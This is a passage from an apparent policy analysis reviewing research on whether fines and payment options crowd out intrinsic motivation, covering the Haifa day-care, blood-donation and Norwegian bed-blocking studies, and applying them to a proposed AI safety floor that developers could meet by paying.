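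Laboratory experiments help to separate fear of punishment from conscience, because the rules can spell out every consequence. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, both players knew all the payoffs, so they could not learn from a fine that there was no worse penalty. Incentives still displaced voluntary effort. Crowding out can therefore happen without people discovering the worst possible penalty, though that discovery could still have been the main cause in Haifa.

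### What a good act shows about the person

People also do their duty because of what it shows about them. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models a good act as having three possible motives: concern for the cause, desire for money and desire for a good reputation. Observers see the act and have to guess at the motives. If nobody is paying, the act is good evidence of concern. A payment adds a financial reason to act, but because some people then act for the money, observers give everyone less credit, which weakens the reputational motive.

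In the model, a fine for failing works like a reward for complying. After the Haifa fine was introduced, a parent who arrived on time might have been doing so to save ten shekels rather than out of consideration, as before.

In the simplest case, where people's concern for the cause and their desire for money vary independently, observers' estimate of a person's concern responds to her good conduct with a weight of

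*ρ* = 1 / (1 + *θ*²*y*²)

Here *y* is the payment and *θ* measures how much people differ in their desire for money, compared with how much they differ in their concern for the cause. With no payment, the weight is 1. If *θ* is 1, a payment of 1 reduces the weight to a half and a payment of 2 reduces it to a fifth. The more people differ in their desire for money, the faster a payment weakens the signal.

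One of the cases that Bénabou and Tirole plot shows how this can outweigh the attraction of the money. Leaving out the shame of looking greedy, and using their numbers, the average amount of good conduct is

4 + 3*y* + 36 / (1 + 0.04*y*²)

The 4 represents people's concern for the cause, 3*y* the pull of the money, and the last term the pull of reputation. The total is 40 with no payment. It rises to 41.6 at a payment of 1, falls to about 36.8 at a payment of 6, and passes 40 again only when the payment exceeds 9. If nobody cared about reputation, the last term would vanish and conduct would improve steadily as the payment rose. Bénabou and Tirole also find that even a tiny payment can backfire. For this to happen, people must mind looking greedy, and observers must be much less sure of people's appetite for money than of their commitment to the task.

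A person can also be the observer of her own conduct. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their record, and a payment makes that record harder to interpret. The same equations apply, so the argument extends to conduct that nobody else sees.

Bénabou and Tirole call an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson a striking match for their model. The experiment asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of women and 28 percent of men agreed. With a payment of about $7, the women's rate fell to 30 percent, while the men's rose to 37 percent, a change that could be due to chance. When donors could give the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53 percent. The model fits if women care more than men about being seen as compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole ask the reader to accept.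 But the charity option also let donors treat giving blood as a gift again rather than a sale, so the result supports the idea that payment changes the meaning of the act just as well.

Changing who is watching can help distinguish the effect of reputation from the effect of a change in meaning. If reputation is the cause, a payment should do little harm when nobody can see the act or the actor doesn't care what it shows about them. If the payment has turned the act into a purchase, the audience should matter less. In the Haifa case, reputation seems a weaker explanation than the other two, because few people would think a parent had come on time just to avoid a $2.70 fine.

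### The feeling of being controlled

Psychologists began studying crowding out with experiments on interesting tasks such as puzzles. Typically, they reward one group for doing the task and not another, then let everyone choose whether to continue, and measure how long people do. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for working on the task reduced persistence by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Positive feedback increased persistence.

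Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that rewards and praise affect motivation differently because they affect people's sense of autonomy differently. People who experience a reward as an attempt to control them come to feel that they are doing the task for whoever is paying. They usually take praise as a sign that they are good at something they chose to do. The same payment could therefore strengthen or weaken their motivation, depending on whether they see it as control or recognition.

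The economist Bruno Frey brought this idea into economics and applied it to fines, commands and regulations as well as rewards. In his theory, outside intervention can weaken people's motivation by making them feel that they no longer decide for themselves, or that nobody appreciates the commitment they already had (Frey and Jegen, 2000, *Motivation Crowding Theory*). An intervention that they find supportive strengthens, or "crowds in", their motivation.

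The formal version resembles the compliance model, with effort that varies by degrees. A person raises her performance until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. An outside intervention can make slacking more expensive, which raises performance, and can also reduce the satisfaction of doing well, which lowers it. Frey and Jegen write the net result as

d*P*/d*E* = (*B*ₚₑ − *C*ₚₑ) / (*C*ₚₚ − *B*ₚₚ)

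*P* is performance and *E* is the strength of the intervention. *B*ₚₑ is the intervention's effect on the satisfaction from a little more performance, and *C*ₚₑ is its effect on the cost of that extra performance. The denominator is positive because extra performance becomes more costly and less rewarding as performance rises. A stronger intervention therefore lowers performance when it reduces the satisfaction by more than it reduces the cost. For a person who either complies or does not, the equivalent condition is *m*₀ − *m*₁ > *p*.

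Frey and Jegen draw on Barkema's study of 116 managers in Dutch firms, which suggests that the effect of control depends on who exercises it. Managers worked longer hours when a parent company evaluated them more regularly and formally. They worked shorter hours when their own chief executive controlled them more closely, and control by the board had no clear relationship with hours. Frey and Jegen infer that control feels like distrust when it comes from someone close, but not when it is impersonal. These findings are correlations, though, and a chief executive may supervise some managers more closely because they are already slacking.

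Most of the evidence for autonomy concerns interest, but parents collect their children from day care on time out of duty, not enjoyment. Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, cover duties in a separate part of their theory, on internalisation, the process by which people make an outside demand their own. The puzzle experiments do not test whether a charge can undo that process. The Haifa fine was also not especially controlling, since it left parents free to come late if they paid. When Frey and Jegen discuss Haifa, they rely mainly on the idea of a changed meaning.

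### Having paid, people feel free to do less

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for a pattern in which people who have just done something good feel freer to behave worse. A payment could count as the good deed. A parent who has paid for being late may feel that she has done her share for the centre, and then make less effort to be on time or to do anything else for it.

An experiment could distinguish licensing from treating lateness as a purchase in two ways. First, a price can change what lateness means to everyone who reads the notice, while licensing should affect only parents who have paid or expect to. Second, licensing should spread to other duties. A parent who feels that she has already given enough has a new reason to skip the centre's cleaning day, while one who has come to see late pickup as a service does not. The Haifa data cover only lateness, so they cannot show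 whether other duties were affected. The timing is mild evidence against licensing, because lateness more than doubled within four weeks even though parents paid their fines only once a month.

*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) comes closest to a test, although the experiment had a different purpose. Participants could take money from another person. Some faced a fixed fee before taking anything, and others an equal fine afterwards. Only the presentation differed, because the actual payment came at the end of the session in both cases. Under either charge, fewer people took money, but those who did took more. Part of that increase could have come from people trying to split the money equally. For example, a participant with 200 points would take 300 from someone with 800 to split the total equally. With a charge of 100 points, the participant would have to take 350 to split what remains equally.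 Teixeira ruled this explanation out by comparing situations that left participants with the same options after the charge was deducted, and people still took more.

Participants also thought that taking a large amount was more acceptable when there was a charge. Teixeira sums up their attitude as "if you do, you should make the most of it." This could be licensing, but it could equally be people wanting their money's worth. If having paid made people feel free to take more, the fee should have increased the amounts taken by more than the fine did, because people had already paid the fee when they chose how much to take. The increase was about the same under both. The fee was also the better deterrent overall, because it led more people to take nothing.

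### After the fee ends

Removing the fee gives another way to compare the explanations. If the moral cost stays at *m*₁, the person now complies only when *c* ≤ *m*₁. This limit is *p* lower than the limit under the fee, so compliance falls further. In the example, the parent's limit fell from 40 shekels to 25 when the fee was introduced, and it falls again to 15 when the fee is removed. If her moral cost recovers fully, her limit returns to 40.

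The Haifa results rule out a full recovery over the few weeks measured, but do not clearly show the further fall. The average for the whole fine period includes the early weeks, when lateness was still climbing, so the last four weeks of the fine are a better comparison. In the first study, late pickups averaged 19.5 per centre in those weeks and 18.7 in the four weeks after the fine ended. In the model, a flat count means either that parents' guilt recovered by about the size of the fine, or that the fine was too small to change many decisions. In the second study, lateness rose again when the fine ended, as the model predicts if *m*₁ persisted.

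Information most easily explains why lateness outlasts the fine, since parents cannot unlearn that the owner is mild. Licensing should fade once people stop paying, and reputation should recover because arriving on time no longer saves a parent money. Bénabou and Tirole do allow for lasting change, since coming late is less shameful when many others do it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a similar idea that doesn't depend on shame. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for two, so once several parents are late, the others have less reason to hurry. A temporary fine could therefore move a centre from a stable pattern of punctuality to a stable pattern of lateness.

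Laboratory results conflict on whether crowding out persists after a fine ends. Hargreaves Heap, Levi and Ramalingam (2020), in *Crowding-out the in-group bias*, copied the three phases of the day-care study. They assigned people to a Yellow or a Green group, asked them to share money with members of both, and then fined anyone who did not favour their own group. Participants who had favoured their own group from the start did so less once the fine was in force. This is unusually clean evidence of crowding out, because the fine gave them no financial reason to change. The effect disappeared when the fine ended. Loyalty to a group assigned minutes earlier may recover more easily than a habit of punctuality, or there may have been less of it to lose.

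In eight experiments by Gächter and colleagues, one player offered a wage and another chose how hard to work. After a period with fines or bonuses, workers put in less effort even under contracts that had neither, and the effect was largest when the same pairs kept working together. This was mainly because employers offered lower wages after using incentives. Workers responded to a given wage much as before. Workers who seem to have lost their sense of duty may therefore be reacting to less generous employers.

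### A price fixed by statute

A statute that lets people pay instead of performing a duty leaves them much less to guess than the notice in Haifa did, because it states the payment and normally also the penalty for neither performing nor paying. Once the law is in force, firms have little left to learn about the worst that can happen. They could still learn something when it passes, if they had feared strict regulation and find that the government will accept a modest payment. Even then, they may expect lawsuits, public anger or a tougher law later. A requirement without a payment option would publish its penalties too, so what firms learn about penalties cannot explain much of any difference between the effects of the two rules.

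The option to pay might even be better for people's sense of autonomy, because it leaves them more choice than an order to do the work. A statute is also impersonal, like the distant parent companies in Barkema's study. Those who resent the requirement as a sign of distrust would do so with or without the option to pay.

The effect on reputation depends on the price and on whether outsiders can see who paid and who did the work. In the compliance model, someone who does the work when paying would be cheaper must have a motive other than saving money, so a low price makes commitment fairly easy to recognize. As the price approaches the cost of the work, observers find it harder to tell whether someone did the work out of commitment or to save money. If the public sees only that everyone has complied, doing the work earns no credit.

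A payment can change how people see a duty even when the terms are clear. Parents in Haifa had to infer from a fine that they could buy extra time, whereas a law that lets developers pay instead of doing safety work openly sets a price. Where the money goes may also matter. In the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues, pro-social people complied less under a fine that went to their partner, and a payment that funds the missing safety work elsewhere resembles that fine. Such a payment would also repair some of the harm, so part of the fall in guilt would be justified. How much depends on how well the purchased work replaces the work that people no longer do themselves.

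Licensing does not depend on uncertainty either, since it starts when people pay, so publishing a price would not prevent it. However, the evidence that payments of this kind lead to licensing is the most limited of the five.

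## How often payments weaken motivation

These explanations show how a payment could weaken a person's sense of duty, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tested this on blood donors, fundraisers, farmers and many others, with conflicting results. Most of the studies offered rewards to people who did the right thing, whereas a payment option charges a developer that falls short. Studies of fines are therefore more relevant, but there are far fewer.

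### Titmuss and the blood donors

In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying for blood could reduce the supply. He compared the United States, which had a paid system, with Britain, which relied on volunteers. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, an IZA World of Labor review of later research, explains that he made two claims. Payment would attract poorer people who needed the money and were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis. It would also drive away people who gave out of altruism. Only the second claim is about crowding out, and Frey and Jegen call it a hunch for which Titmuss had no serious evidence. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, who both reviewed the book, saw no reason why a higher price should bring in less blood.

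More than thirty years later, *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, by Mellström and Johannesson, tested the claim with the experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite in support of their model. It covered 262 students at Gothenburg University (Bénabou and Tirole give 238) in Sweden, which does not pay blood donors. Mellström and Johannesson offered students who were not yet donors a health examination, the first step to becoming one. The examination took about half an hour, including the bus ride. They randomly divided the students into three groups. The first was offered nothing for attending, the second was offered 50 Swedish kronor (SEK), about $7, and the third could choose between keeping the SEK 50 and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

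| Students who agreed | No payment | SEK 50 | SEK 50 to keep or give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 of 54 (52%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 26 of 49 (53%) |
| Men | 10 of 35 (29%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| All | 38 of 89 (43%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |

For the whole sample, the fall from 43 to 33 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.185). Among women, both the fall under payment (p = 0.024) and the recovery with the charity option (p = 0.020) were statistically significant. Neither difference was significant among men. But Mellström and Johannesson had not predicted that women and men would differ, and splitting a sample after the fact makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. When they adjusted for the students' faculty, the p-value for the women's fall rose to 0.062. A fairer test compares the two changes directly. The women's rate fell by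 22 points and the men's rose by 9. Based on the counts in the table, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. This is suggestive evidence of crowding out, but the estimate of the women's fall comes from only 104 people.

The sample may also have hidden some of the effect. The researchers left out 98 students who had recently given blood and presumably cared most about it. Students also tend to be short of money, so SEK 50 should appeal to them more than to most people.

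The AI Futures donation route would let a developer give compute instead of doing the safety work. The Gothenburg experiment did not test that kind of exchange, because the students who donated also did the good deed. Most of the students who had the charity option and agreed to the examination gave the money away (20 of 26 women and 9 of 13 men). Mellström and Johannesson point out that students in the ordinary payment group could also have given their SEK 50 to charity afterwards, so a simple loss of intrinsic motivation does not explain why the explicit option made such a difference. A wish to show generosity explains it better.

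### Waste sites, volunteers and fundraisers

The best-known result outside blood donation comes from a survey about nuclear waste. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss region whether they would accept a waste repository in their community. According to Frey and Jegen, 50.8 percent said yes. When the researchers repeated the question but added that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. They offered different respondents 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs per person per year, and the amount made no significant difference. These sums were substantial, since the median household in the survey earned about 5,250 francs a month and would have received about 4 to 12 percent of its annual income for each member.

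Frey and Jegen conclude that compensation displaced a sense of civic duty. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents were first asked it without an offer of money. Someone who has just agreed out of duty may refuse the money to show that it didn't buy her agreement, and might still accept it if the repository were actually going to be built. A later randomised choice experiment on nuclear power and waste, by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, casts doubt on how general the result is. It found that economic incentives reduced free riding, in which people want the benefits of nuclear power but refuse to bear its burdens.

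Frey and Jegen also describe a study of 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania, where a developer wanted to build a site for radioactive waste. Tripling the cash offer reduced the supervisors' willingness to support the project by 11 percentage points, but only after the researchers allowed for the extra public support that the supervisors expected the money to bring. In practice, that extra support might have outweighed the supervisors' reluctance. Frey and Jegen also report a study of volunteers in Switzerland. Receiving any payment reduced volunteering by about four hours, though hours rose with the size of the payment. At the typical payment, volunteers still worked less than they would have unpaid.

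The fundraising evidence is stronger because researchers could count the money. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), published in the *European Economic Review*, repeated an earlier experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini with a larger sample of 245 pairs of high school students. Some pairs could keep 1 percent of what they collected for charity, and others 10 percent. Other pairs received no money, but the researchers stressed the importance of the task and promised them public recognition. The rest had no incentive.

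Pairs offered a 1 percent commission collected less than pairs with no incentive, and pairs promised recognition collected the most. The students knew that the researchers would pay the commission, so they had no reason to hold back for fear of costing the charity money. In this experiment, a small payment reduced actual charitable work. The result confirms one of Gneezy and Rustichini's findings, but nobody has yet confirmed their day-care fine finding in the same way.

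### Evidence against a general effect

The IZA review offers a simple explanation for why studies disagree. Those that found crowding out mostly asked people what they would do or observed people who knew they were in a study, while those that found rewards effective mostly observed people who did not know. People may tell a researcher that money would put them off because that seems the respectable answer. This explanation fits the Swiss survey but is less convincing for the Gothenburg students and the fundraisers, who had to give up their own time.

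Larger trials with blood donors have generally found that rewards increase donations. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, studied more than 10,000 previous donors over three months. Lottery tickets increased donations, mainly among the less motivated donors, and donations did not drop after the offer ended. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, in *Rewarding Altruism*, tested rewards on nearly 100,000 people and found that more valuable rewards produced more donations. Some donors changed when they gave or travelled to blood drives that offered rewards, so donations dipped briefly after the rewards ended. Researchers who looked only at those weeks could have mistaken the change in timing for a loss of motivation.

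*Small Quasi-Cash Rewards* (Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert, 2025) reports a Belgian trial showing that even a tiny reward can increase plasma donations. Red Cross donors in Flanders normally receive one €1.50 thank-you coupon for giving blood and two for giving plasma, the liquid part of blood. Telling donors about these coupons increased plasma donations by 4.6 percent a month on average, and offering a third coupon for plasma raised them by a further 7.1 percent a month over six months. People's answers to a separate survey suggested that donors likely gave more because they wanted to return the favour and took the extra coupon as a sign of greater need.

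The extra coupon also reduced blood donations at the centres by 3.3 percent a month. The trial's registration, *Small quasi-cash rewards for plasma donations* (2024), had listed a shift from blood to plasma among the questions to test. Donors can shift without losing motivation, because an equally generous donor may choose the donation that earns more. But when donors shift in this way, a researcher who counts only the rewarded activity will overstate the total benefit. A charge for missing safety research could have a similar side effect if a developer met the target by taking people away from safety work that did not count towards it.

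The broadest evidence about what happens after payments end comes from conservation. Some governments and charities pay farmers, fishers and other resource users to protect nature, and critics fear that these people will do less than before once the money stops. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted and did not reduce it after they ended. Both results held whether the benefits of conservation went to local users or to outsiders.

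This is good evidence that payments don't usually do lasting damage, though it comes from experimental games rather than years of managing a forest. Vorlaufer and colleagues question how well current experiments measure crowding out and how far the results apply elsewhere. Their average could also hide a loss among some people and a gain among others.

An experiment in Senegal shows what such an average might hide. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025), Lancker, Iyer and colleagues gave 2,058 people real money and asked how much of it they would donate to a public good. Each person played two games in random order, one with no reward for donating and one that rewarded donations up to a fixed threshold. People who gave more than the threshold without a reward had no financial reason to give less with one, because the reward did not change the cost of donating beyond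 the threshold. But they gave 13 percent less, and the fall was largest among those who had been most generous.

When people are selected because they gave a lot in one game, some decline in the other is likely by chance. Lancker and colleagues reply that chance would produce the same decline in either order, whereas the decline was much larger when the game with the reward came second. But the threshold may also have suggested to people how much was enough. Those who saw it in the first game could have remembered it in the second, which could explain why the gap between the games was smaller in that order. If so, the target mattered more than the money. A safety floor would also set a target, with or without a payment option, so developers that already did more than the minimum might cut back in either case.

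### When people also act for themselves

Crowding out may be less of a problem when people already have selfish reasons to do the right thing. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) make this argument about vaccination in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*. Payment can make it less clear whether someone gave to charity out of concern for others. Vaccination never showed much about that concern, because it protects the person vaccinated as well as others, so payment changes little about what it shows. The researchers predicted no crowding out for behaviour with mixed motives, and found none in their experiment.

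Other studies of vaccination have conflicting results. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) surveyed 513 vaccine-hesitant adults in the United States. One in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. Raising the subject of payment also reduced the share who saw the vaccine as safe by 9 percentage points, which suggests that some took the offer as a warning. But *Incentives to Vaccinate*, a field experiment with 5,324 people, used administrative records and found that a guaranteed $20 increased vaccination by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run, with no harm to later vaccination. As with blood donation, people's answers suggest more crowding out than their behaviour does.

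Safety research at an AI company also has mixed motives, since it can protect the company's revenue and reputation as well as the public. If Kornhauser and colleagues are right, a payment option would do less harm there than at a charity. The argument may not apply to employees who turned down better-paid work to do safety research, because their choice is much stronger evidence of their motives than the company's choice to do the research is of its own.

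### Publication bias

The average result of published studies can be misleading if researchers and journals prefer certain results. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) tested for this bias in 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. Each estimate was converted to a partial correlation, which measures how closely pay and performance are related on a scale from −1 to 1. Before any correction for this bias, the average was 0.046, which is very small.

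Their basic test relies on small studies being less precise, so that they need a larger effect to reach statistical significance. If journals favour positive, significant results, the least precise published studies will show the largest effects. Extending this pattern to a perfectly precise study gives an estimate without the bias. Most of the methods Cala and colleagues tried gave a corrected correlation of about 0.02, which would explain only 0.04 percent of the variation in performance. According to one of these methods, positive, significant results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

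The studies measure performance in schoolwork, games, jobs and charitable tasks, not people's sense of duty, so their results don't establish crowding out. Suppose a bonus leads someone to do ten more units of work, while a loss of interest leads her to do nine fewer. Her output rises by one unit, just as it would if the bonus added one unit and her interest stayed the same, so performance data cannot distinguish the two cases.

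The bias that Cala and colleagues found favours results showing that pay works, which is what economists tend to expect. Research that sets out to show crowding out may have the opposite bias, because a finding that payment backfires is memorable. Cala and colleagues point out that none of the psychology meta-analyses in this field corrected for publication bias. That includes the one by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, which may therefore have overstated the loss of interest.

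### Rewards compared with fines

Paying someone $10 to be punctual and charging her $10 for being late create the same financial incentive, because either way lateness leaves her $10 worse off than punctuality. But they might affect motivation differently, because only the fine can look like a price for neglecting the duty. The trials with rewarded donors could not detect this effect, so they give only limited reassurance about a payment option, and the Gothenburg result is limited evidence against one for the same reason.

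Deposits on drinks cans fall between the two. The buyer pays a deposit in the shop and loses it if they don't return the can. In *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson studied recycling in Sweden as SEK 1 deposits gradually replaced SEK 0.5 deposits on cans, after the country withdrew its half-krona coin. Their records covered about 27 million trips to return cans at 485 shops over 42 months. As the average deposit increased, recycling rose until the deposit reached about SEK 0.7, fell until the deposit reached about SEK 0.85, and then rose again.

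The fall came to 1,093 cans a month in an average shop, or roughly 3 to 6 percent of the total. Even at its lowest point, recycling stayed above its starting level, so the higher deposit was not a failure overall. The fall ranged from 451 cans in places with few Green Party voters to 2,359 in places with many, which fits the idea that environmentally committed people had more motivation to lose. But the average deposit rose over time nationwide, so other changes in the middle of the period could have distorted the curve.

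Most research on outright fines comes from laboratories. Mellström and Johannesson cite four studies in which fines or minimum performance requirements reduced performance, which also suggests that a safety floor might weaken motivation even without a payment option. Frey and Jegen describe a game about work contracts in which people did more when the contract relied on trust than when it relied on fines. They also report an experiment in which players decided whether to keep a contract and faced varying chances of a penalty for breaking it. Players were most trustworthy when enforcement was weak, because their partners then chose carefully whom to deal with. A moderate chance of a penalty made them less trustworthy. When a penalty was almost certain, they kept the contract because breaking it would probably have left them worse off.

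These results agree with the Haifa day-care study, but they do not show that fines usually backfire. Lateness fell in Asnières after the town introduced its graduated fine, and some of the laboratory fines described earlier worked as intended. The closest thing to a large comparison comes from Cala and colleagues, whose data include 237 estimates for incentives presented as a loss. Before any correction, their average correlation with performance was 0.040, compared with 0.048 for incentives presented as a gain, so the presentation seems to matter little for performance. These data do not show whether people feel differently about neglecting a duty when they can pay for it, and the evidence on that question is still limited to a small number of experiments.

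### When crowding out appears

*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weaken social motives but sometimes strengthen them. Four conditions seem to make this weakening more likely, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Writers most often say that payments weaken motivation when they are small. The fundraisers who were paid 1 percent fit this pattern, as do the participants in Gneezy and Rustichini's IQ test who earned a trivial bonus. But Belgian donors responded well to a coupon worth €1.50, and Swiss respondents were as unwilling to accept a repository for 7,500 francs a year as for 2,500. The amount alone doesn't predict the effect well because, in the compliance model, it matters only relative to the motivation that the payment displaces, which researchers rarely measure.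 For an AI developer, a payment of many millions of dollars could still be small if the safety work would have cost several times as much.

There is more consistent evidence that crowding out is worse when people were strongly motivated to begin with. The most generous participants in Senegal cut back most, Swedish recycling fell most where the Green Party was popular, and lottery tickets worked best on less committed blood donors. In three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 alumni, *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* found that drawing attention to an incentive helped more when people cared less about the cause. This is partly because an incentive can't weaken a sense of duty that someone doesn't have. If the pattern holds for companies, a payment option would do most harm at developers that already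 take safety seriously. It could still increase total safety work by making the other developers pay.

Incentives also seem to do more harm when people take them as a sign of distrust, as Frey and Jegen's theory predicts. Their evidence includes Swiss tax records, which show that the share of income people hid was 7.7 percentage points below the all-canton average in cantons with more direct democracy. But cantons differ in many other ways, so the records do not prove that trust made people more honest. The Belgian coupons and the recognition for student fundraisers also fit the theory, since both expressed thanks. No study described here kept the sum fixed and varied only how much trust the offer conveyed.

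*Doing Good or Doing Well?* (Ariely, Bracha and Meier) found that money is more likely to backfire when others can see the good deed, as the reputation model predicts. The Gothenburg students also made their choice in front of others who had received the same offer. Those who refused the examination left the room, while those who agreed stayed to fill in a form. Fines, by contrast, may work better when others can see them. The punitive fine that Kurz and colleagues tested worked only in public, perhaps because onlookers then learned who had broken the rule.

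## Organisations charged for falling short

The parents, donors and volunteers in these studies made their own decisions and gained or lost their own money. A safety floor would apply to a company, where one group sets the budget, another does the safety work, and nobody pays with their own money. There is less research on charges for organisations. The most useful cases are Norwegian charges for leaving patients in hospital, and German and Austrian levies on firms that employ too few disabled workers.

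### Fines for late collection of patients

Norway's municipalities run nursing homes and home care, while the state runs the hospitals. A patient who has finished treatment but still needs care stays in hospital until the municipality has a place for her. Health economists call this bed-blocking. From 1999 some hospitals charged municipalities for it and others did not. The charge was optional for hospitals and began only on the tenth day after the hospital declared a patient ready to leave (Kverndokk and Melberg, 2016, *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking*).

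Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2008), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, studied a change in the areas that two large hospitals served. Some care providers moved from a hospital that fined them for delays in taking patients back to one that did not, and others moved the opposite way. Bed-blocking fell among providers that left the fining hospital and rose among those that joined it. In a 2010 article, Holmås and colleagues found that hospital stays were longer under the hospital that fined. They conclude that the fine crowded out the providers' intrinsic motivation, so that providers made less effort to take patients back.

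The design rules out two other explanations for the result. Lasting differences between good and bad providers cannot explain it, because a provider that changes hospitals keeps its own staff and nursing-home places. A national trend cannot explain it either, because it would have moved both groups in the same direction. Substitution is also ruled out, because the fine made delay more expensive and so would have reduced it, but delay increased.

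The study's weakness is that it covered only two hospitals, so a provider that moved from one to the other was affected by every difference between them, not just the fine. Kverndokk and Melberg describe this as a comparison between a fine and closer cooperation without punishment. They also say Holmås and colleagues found that a dedicated office and staff for speeding up transfers had a large effect on bed-blocking. Providers that left the fining hospital may therefore have gained the help of a discharge office, without any change in their sense of duty. The study is better evidence that cooperation can work better than a modest fine than that the fine itself did harm.

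### Norway's national charge

In January 2012 Norway's Coordination Reform made the charge compulsory everywhere. Municipalities had to pay NOK 4,000 a day from the first day after the hospital declared a patient ready to leave. The government also moved NOK 560 million from hospital budgets to municipalities to pay for the care. At NOK 4,000 a day, the 128,157 blocked days of 2011 would have cost about NOK 513 million. Municipalities as a group could therefore have paid the fee without changing anything and been no worse off, but any municipality that took patients sooner could keep what it saved in fees.

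Most seem to have done so. Kverndokk and Melberg used a registry of every Norwegian hospital admission and found that blocked days fell by 58 percent in a year, to 53,581. The average hospital stay of patients who needed municipal care fell from 14.2 days before the reform to 7.8 days after it.

Hospitals changed their behaviour too, because they now earned money whenever a municipality was slow. The number of patients they reported as ready for municipal care rose by 94 percent in the first year. Kverndokk and Melberg used the age, sex and diagnosis of earlier patients to predict how long hospitals would have treated later ones, and found that treatment of those who needed municipal care was about 22 percent shorter than predicted. They roughly estimate that declaring patients ready earlier would have added about 50,000 blocked days if municipalities had not responded, so municipalities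 must have speeded up by more than the 58 percent indicates. The fall in average stays is also harder to interpret, because some of the additional patients were probably less ill. A safety floor could create a similar incentive for whoever receives the payments. A nonprofit that depends on payments from developers that fall short would lose income if they all began to do the work themselves.

Shorter stays could save little if patients were soon readmitted. The evidence is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Effects of introducing a fee for inpatient overstays* (Ambugo and Hagen, 2019) studied deaths and readmissions within 60 days among patients with lung disease, heart failure, hip fracture or stroke, and found no strong evidence of harm overall. Readmissions did rise among stroke patients in places with many patients who needed follow-up care, but with two outcomes and four patient groups, one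 such result could easily be due to chance. However, *Reform influences location of death* cites findings that readmissions among older adults rose after the reform, and that mortality rose by 15 percent among patients discharged to one nursing home.

Every municipality faced the new charge at once, so there was no control group. The reform also made municipalities pay a fifth of the cost of some hospital treatment, and a new electronic messaging system arrived in the same period. Even so, the fall was so large and fast that it is hard to believe the charge had no effect. The charge also did not make things worse on average, whereas the earlier fine may have.

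### Why one charge worked and the other may not have

Price is the simplest explanation. Hospitals reported roughly 25,000 patients a year as ready for municipal care before the reform, which works out at an average wait of about five days each in 2011. The typical wait therefore ended before the old charge began. A municipality could read the rule as permission to take ten days and would rarely pay anything. In the compliance model, a payment must outweigh whatever motivation it displaces, so a charge like this is the kind most likely to backfire. The 2012 fee was higher, began at once and applied to every patient.

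Other countries' experience, as Kverndokk and Melberg summarise it, roughly fits this pattern:

| Charge for blocked beds | Amount per day | Did hospitals have to collect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1999–2011 | Lower than in 2012, from the tenth day | No | More delay than under a cooperating hospital, in one study |
| England, from 2003 | £100, or £120 in the south-east | Most chose not to | Small fall in delays |
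| Denmark, from 2007 | About DKK 2,000, half the Norwegian fee | Yes | Limited effect |
| Norway, from 2012 | NOK 4,000, from the first day | Yes | 58 percent fewer blocked days in a year |

The four cases differ in many ways, so they cannot establish how the effect depends on price. In England, for instance, one study suggested that government grants for reducing delays had done more than the fee.

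The grants point to a second explanation, that an organisation's response depends on whether it has any practical alternative to paying. A municipality with no free places cannot take a patient, however large the fee. Norway transferred money to municipalities along with the charge, which helped them increase their own capacity. *Coordination between primary and secondary care* (La Rocca and Hoholm, 2017) draws on interviews with 27 people at a hospital, seven municipalities and a regional health authority. It reports that some municipalities had hired more nurses, brought in hospital nurses to train their staff, or set aside "observation beds" for patients whose needs were unclear.

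National coverage may also have mattered. Before 2012 individual hospitals decided whether to impose fines, and providers who saw another hospital manage without them could easily take a fine as a sign of distrust. A fee that parliament imposes on every municipality does not imply distrust of any particular one. This fits Frey's theory that people resent control less when it is impersonal, but neither Norwegian study tested it.

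The two studies also have different baselines. Holmås and colleagues compared a fine with no fine, while the 2012 reform replaced a weak charge with a strong one. If the weak charge had already persuaded municipalities that they could buy extra days, the strong one had less motivation left to crowd out. Both results could then be correct, because a modest charge would make things worse than no charge and a large one would make them better again. The reform could be used to test this, because some hospitals had never used the old fee. If charges crowd out motivation, municipalities served by those hospitals should have improved less in 2012 than the others. Kverndokk and Melberg give only national totals, which do not separate the two groups.

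### Levies in place of hiring

Laws on employing disabled people more closely resemble a safety floor with a payment option. They require companies to employ a minimum number of disabled workers and charge a fixed sum for each place a company leaves unfilled.

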